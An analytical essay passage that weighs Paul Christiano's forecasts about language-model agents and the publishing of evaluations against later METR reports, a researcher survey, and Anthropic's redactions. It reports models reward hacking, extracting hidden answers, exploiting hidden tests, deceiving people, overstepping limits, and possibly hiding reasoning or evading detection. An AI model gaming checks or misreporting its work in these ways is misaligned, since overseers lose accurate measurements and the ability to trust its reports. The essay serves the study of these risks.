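Christiano wrote only that agents "could" become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared, but the reward hacking came first. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, eventually cheated in every run of one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. METR saw similar behaviour in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. METR thought this might be because the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to exploit and may have prompted the model to try. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different scaffolding.

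A year later, cheating was common enough to make measurements unreliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run in ReAct. In one task the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In another it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if METR counted cheating as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither number robust. It also noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

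METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was overt enough for OpenAI to catch, but warned that a later model might show fewer faults only because it had learned to evade detection.

Other evidence suggests that this behavior is general. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents that write the expected test results into their code and reason explicitly about fooling the grader, sometimes while citing the instruction that forbids it. It cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit rationale in the chain of thought. These rationales help with monitoring, but the other 28% of episodes lack one, and Thaman thinks models often present an exploit as a legitimate solution.

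In early 2026, METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at tasks that called for strategic judgement. By that standard, serious reward hacking arrived before agents were as useful as people, in 2025 at the latest. METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished, which seems serious enough to count. One could still defend Christiano by reading "serious" to mean a threat to human control, since METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

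This failure probably follows from the first one. Christiano had assumed that agents could work without measurable goals, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards depends on them. Once that method proved so effective, developers had a strong reason to create such goals.

### A similar case, and its author's second thoughts

In April 2023, three months before Christiano's post, Nadav Brandes made a similar argument in *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI*. He thought that models of roughly GPT-4's ability, called many times in a chain, might come close to human level, and that people could follow the chain even though they couldn't follow what happened inside a single call. He also argued that language models are like a chess program that learns by predicting human moves. Such a program will end up weaker than one that learns by trying to win, because only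 the program that predicts human moves is anchored to human skill.

Brandes also expected people to discover that agents work better when developers train the model to communicate well with its future self. He worried that this training would reward agentic behaviour, with unpredictable results, and advised against training models on tasks that require planning ahead and reward long-term consequences.

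Brandes returned to the subject in December 2024, after OpenAI's reports on its reasoning models o1 and o3. In *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, he argued that making reinforcement learning central to training removes most of the reasons for his earlier confidence. In his view, training now rewards models for planning ahead, and their ability no longer naturally levels off near the human level, because the aim is to solve problems rather than imitate people. He added that a chain of thought rewarded only for its result may carry hidden information in sentences that look logical. He still considered pure language models relatively safe, even when chained together, and thought humanity would be safer sticking with them for the time being. He admitted that he had perhaps been too optimistic about how much economic effort would go into improving systems without improving the underlying models.

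His warning about planning and ambition fits the later evidence on reward hacking quite well, but his claim about chains of thought goes further than the evidence supports. He wrote that people could no longer trust them to represent a model's true reasoning, whereas METR found in 2025 and 2026 that they remained informative on hard tasks. He argues that the model is free to hide things in its reasoning because the reward ignores what the reasoning looks like. Brandes and Korbak and colleagues start from the same fact but conclude that the model has little reason to hide anything. Both conclusions could be right at different stages, if heavier training or awareness of monitoring eventually gives models a reason.

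### Why the safety claim survives a failed forecast

Christiano forecast what developers would build. He also claimed that agents built mostly from readable steps would be comparatively safe, and that claim could still be true even if developers built something else.

Refuting the claim would require comparing two agents of about equal ability, one that gets its ability from scaffolding and the other from training on results, and finding that the first is no safer. METR's comparison of scaffolds can't do this, because it used the same trained models throughout and measured ability rather than safety. Reward hacking became conspicuous along with the kind of training Christiano wanted to minimize, which fits his reasoning, but this is weak support without a comparison to an equally capable agent that never had such training.

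The failed forecasts weaken Christiano's argument because it compares two systems of equal ability. If scaffolding around a model that only imitates people cannot match the best reasoning models, then no such comparison is possible at the highest levels of ability. The claim may be true of weaker systems, but a developer who wants the strongest agent has to give up some ability to get the safer design, and Christiano had hoped to keep that sacrifice small.

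Part of the comparison also applies to reasoning models. A developer can often reach the same ability with either a smaller model that reasons at length in text or a larger one that does more computation inside each step. Christiano's argument favours the smaller model, as does the limit on what a transformer can work out without writing. But the smaller model has usually been rewarded for results in training, which Christiano hoped to avoid, so its advantage lasts only as long as its reasoning stays readable and reasonably honest.

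## Whether publishing evaluation results does more good than harm

Christiano accepts that publishing what agents can do may speed up AI progress by attracting investment and showing researchers what to fix. He thinks these effects are small compared with the benefits, partly because slower progress later would offset some of the speed-up.

### Getting time back

Christiano worried about an overhang because companies in 2023 were spending billions of dollars on larger language models and might spend only millions on agents. If agents then turned out to matter a great deal, a small later investment could bring a sudden jump. Doing the easy work on agents early leaves less of it for when the money arrives, so progress is slower then.

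He put rough numbers on this. Suppose that work on agents brings AI progress forward by one day now. Let c be the number of days that slower progress gives back later, and v the value of a later day, measured in today's days. The net effect is

c × v − 1

Christiano guessed that c was 0.5 and v was about 2, which gives zero. He was sympathetic to values of c from 0 to 0.9, and thought v might be much higher than 2. The table adds a row for a negative c, which would mean that speeding up progress now also speeds up later progress.

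| Days given back (c) | Net effect if v = 2 | Net effect if v = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

If c is zero, it makes no difference how valuable later days are, because none come back.

Christiano valued later days more for two reasons. He expected technical work on risk to grow enormously once AI systems became risky, when researchers could study systems much more like the ones that worry them. He also thought governments respond mainly to what AI can already do. He thought a day of policy work in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected its value to double several more times. He did not count the fact that AI systems will do much of the thinking later on, because he thought this makes later time both more valuable and harder to win back, and that the two effects cancel.

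Christiano thought c varied by kind of progress. It has to average zero, because speeding up everything by a day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer. He expected it to be higher where people had invested little, as with agents in 2023, and well below zero for computer chips. The argument therefore weakens as investment in agents grows. The leading companies now sell agents as major products, so faster work on them should win back fewer days than it would have in 2023.

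Christiano illustrated how an early start could help by imagining that humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with more researchers and a larger number of slower computers. He thought the world would have been safer. AI would already have been using a much larger share of the world's computing hardware, so developers could not easily have scaled up again, and further progress would have taken a great deal of human labour. He also thought AI would have been easier to regulate. But he thought speeding up AI in 2023 would probably do harm, because society was by then investing much more in adapting to AI, and developers were already on course to scale up "distressingly quickly".

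Critics doubted that the lost time would be recovered. One commenter pointed out that early work on agents also builds skill, so developers will know how to use a more powerful model when it arrives. Christiano had argued that if AI companies buy all the available chips today, their next advance has to wait until manufacturers make more. Zvi Mowshowitz replied that higher demand leads manufacturers to make more and better chips sooner, because none of this follows a fixed schedule. If such effects are strong enough, c is negative. Christiano had heard people assert this, but he thought the previous ten years of AI were evidence against it, and he had not seen anyone argue for it in detail.

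Another commenter pointed out that the argument assumes people will survive the next jump in capability. Time regained later is worth nothing if an AI system has already taken control. By Christiano's own guesses, a 10% chance of this would lower the net effect from zero to −0.1. The change is small, but it makes the net effect negative because his central estimate leaves so little margin.

### What better measurement is worth

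Christiano thought measurement would do much more good than harm, by improving precautions and keeping governments better informed. How well developers should protect a model from theft, for example, depends largely on what a thief could do with it. Even a careful developer can go wrong by assuming that a model can't tell a test from real use, or can't find a way around human control. Christiano also expected that, unless a dramatic accident came first, information about capabilities would influence government policy more than investment.

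Christiano gave several reasons for thinking that publishing evaluation results would do little to speed up AI development. The people advancing AI work with language models every day and already have a good sense of what the models can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. AI developers were also already running into limits on computing power and trained staff, which more enthusiasm would not remove. Recent progress had come mainly from larger scale and greater efficiency rather than detailed knowledge of what models get wrong. Useful ideas also tend to occur to several people at once. He wrote that chain of thought appeared several times independently within two months of the release of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model.

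The point about outsiders is plausible for a headline result, such as whether an agent can carry out a phishing attack, but weaker for the detailed accounts of failures that Christiano also wanted ARC Evals to publish. A list of the places where an agent gets stuck is of little use to a legislator, but someone building agents could start working on those problems immediately.

Christiano guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut risk by "tens of percent", and that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. If better understanding cut risk by 20%, that harm would be equivalent to a 2% to 4% rise in risk. He called the ratio a wild guess, and it is based on the judgements above rather than on data. The "tens of percent" refers to a broad improvement in public understanding. Any single report would contribute very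 little to that, so the ratio matters more when deciding whether to publish one.

Christiano also estimates "a 15-30% reduction" but doesn't say what would be reduced. The estimate appears among his reasons for thinking that acceleration does little harm. He may have meant a reduction in risk, but the wording is ambiguous, so readers can't use the figure to check the other two.

### Objections to publishing

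One commenter thought the main question was what people would do anyway, citing ChaosGPT, a version of AutoGPT that someone had instructed to destroy humanity. If people are bound to try something like this, the commenter argued, it is better for evaluators to try it first, carefully and before the model's release. But evaluators may do harm if they build a much better version that nobody else would have attempted. The commenter admitted that nobody knows in advance which case applies.

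Another commenter agreed with Christiano about the value of measurement but worried that AI companies would compete for the best score on ARC Evals' tests to show that they had the most capable model. The commenter suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model that achieved it. The team answered that it had published only how many agents completed each task, which also made models hard to compare. The drawback is that a government can't use such a table to find out whose model needs attention.

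Secrecy can also leave the wrong people uninformed. A third commenter observed that some safety researchers had expected systems like AutoGPT, but many others seemed surprised by them. This could happen again if people who worry about risk keep their findings private while those who build AI talk freely. The commenter still thought most existing secrecy should remain.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute questioned whether evaluations would do much good. He agreed that people probably need to see what AI can do, but thought there was a good chance that evaluations would give "a false sense of security" and fail to measure what matters. He thought even good evaluations might not help, because he saw no workable plan for responding to the dangerous capabilities they revealed. He expected developers either to carry on regardless, perhaps after training their models in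 ways that defeated the tests, or to realise that they were in deep trouble and slow down. He preferred that people start working on hard limits to capabilities straight away, using evaluations to help set and enforce them.

Companies have since written plans of the kind Soares found missing. In September 2023 ARC Evals described responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits to stronger precautions when its models reach stated levels of capability. By February 2025 METR had listed safety policies from eight companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These policies set out how a company will respond to test results, but they only partly answer Soares, because the companies wrote them and usually judge for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold.

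### What other researchers thought

Christiano wrote that small groups shouldn't act alone against the consensus about a risk. He believed that most researchers who think about AI safety supported sharing evaluation results, but said he would become more sceptical if he learned that a majority in some relevant community opposed it.

Ajeya Cotra soon put a closely related question to such a community. She worked at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation that has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, and wanted to fund better measurements of what systems built from language models can do in the real world. In late 2023 she asked 47 relatively senior people, all of whom had worked full time for several years on reducing extreme risks from AI, whether this would do more good than harm. Thirty replied:

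| Overall view of the funding plan | Replies |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Their first instincts were more mixed. Sixteen liked the idea at once, 11 felt torn, and four, including Soares, did not know what to think. Habryka, Christiano's main critic on agents, leaned positive, as long as the money did not pay for large training runs that made models better agents. He had also commented on Christiano's post that sharing information about capabilities was probably still good overall.

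The survey has several weaknesses. Cotra chose whom to ask, and her email said she thought the work would probably bring superhuman AI closer but that the benefits outweighed this. She is married to Christiano, who was one of the respondents. She asked about funding measurements, not about publishing any particular result, and told people to ignore whether the money could do more good elsewhere. But even if all 17 people who didn't answer were opposed, 25 of the 47 she asked would still have been in favour. Without Christiano, whose answers are not public, at least 24 of the other 29 respondents were positive or leaning that way. The survey is good evidence that most of the people Cotra considered well informed did not oppose such work, though it is little help in judging whether they were right.

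Open Philanthropy made $25 million in grants for tests of language-model agents. It acknowledged that such tests might speed up dangerous AI but judged that the benefits outweighed this risk. It refused applications that were mainly about designing better agents, while accepting that some projects might improve agents along the way. ARC Evals could not apply because of the marriage.

### What the evaluators did next

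In *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, a short policy statement, ARC Evals accepted that publishing its methods in full could make harmful capabilities easier to develop. Its rule was that any risks it imposed should be small compared with those imposed by AI developers, and should bring benefits to match. The oversight committee could not overrule the team but could criticise it publicly.

The team became more open after it left Christiano's organisation and took the name METR, which now describes its purpose as informing the public about what advanced AI can do and its risks. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said in February 2025 that she had grown sceptical of companies that think only they are responsible enough to be trusted with information. She thought the case for certain kinds of transparency was strong, and stronger than the case for letting anyone download the models.

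METR's best-known publication is its measurement of "time horizons", which works like this:

1. People with the right expertise do each of a set of computer tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks.
3. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

The first time horizons METR published, in March 2025, ranged from a few seconds for a 2019 model to about an hour for the best models of the time, doubling roughly every seven months. METR later estimated a faster doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023. In 2023, as ARC Evals, it hid which company was ahead, but it now gives a figure for each model by name, so a company can boast of having the longest horizon.

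Some evidence supports Christiano's view that outsiders have more to learn from publication than insiders do. A month before METR published the first results, Rob Wiblin remarked while interviewing Barnes that people in the AI industry were already alarmed by them, but policymakers were only a little aware of what was coming.

It is harder to show that the measurements changed any law. Officials do use METR's expertise: it now gives technical help to the European AI Office and works with the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026, but it concerned a series of incidents involving AI agents, including one in which agents took part in hacking that affected OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano had made an exception for dramatic accidents, which he thought could lead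 governments to act without help from measurement. An effect on investment would be harder still to detect, because companies had many other reasons to spend money on AI.

### The assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published its most ambitious study of a single company, Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises how a small team spent 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

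If that is right, it counts against Christiano's hope of getting time back, because he expected early progress to use up easy improvements and so slow later progress. If today's models help build their successors, early progress can also speed up later progress, which is what the critics meant by momentum. METR's finding makes it harder to assume that c is positive, but it isn't enough to give a value for c, since improved agents may still have used up some easy gains.

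On the day the study was published, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, without mentioning that this applied only to well-defined tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the study had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help.

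METR also found something close to the underestimation that Christiano had warned about. In August, Anthropic had published a report on the risks from its models. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. An outside check was useful here because the company and its evaluators could interpret much the same evidence differently. Their disagreement also gives some support to Soares, since a threshold doesn't work well as a warning if people can't agree whether a model has crossed it.

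Readers could not examine most of that evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's redactions to an earlier report on sabotage by its models and found them justified on balance.

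Anthropic had explained its general approach in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would give evaluators deep access and let them report their conclusions with supporting evidence.

This arrangement fits Christiano's reasoning better than it may seem to, because he never asked companies to reveal how they train models or how they speed up their research. Outsiders can learn a good deal from METR's conclusion alone, while the details would probably be most useful to Anthropic's competitors. But the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to remove the passages it removed for safety, since it would lose money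 if its rivals caught up.
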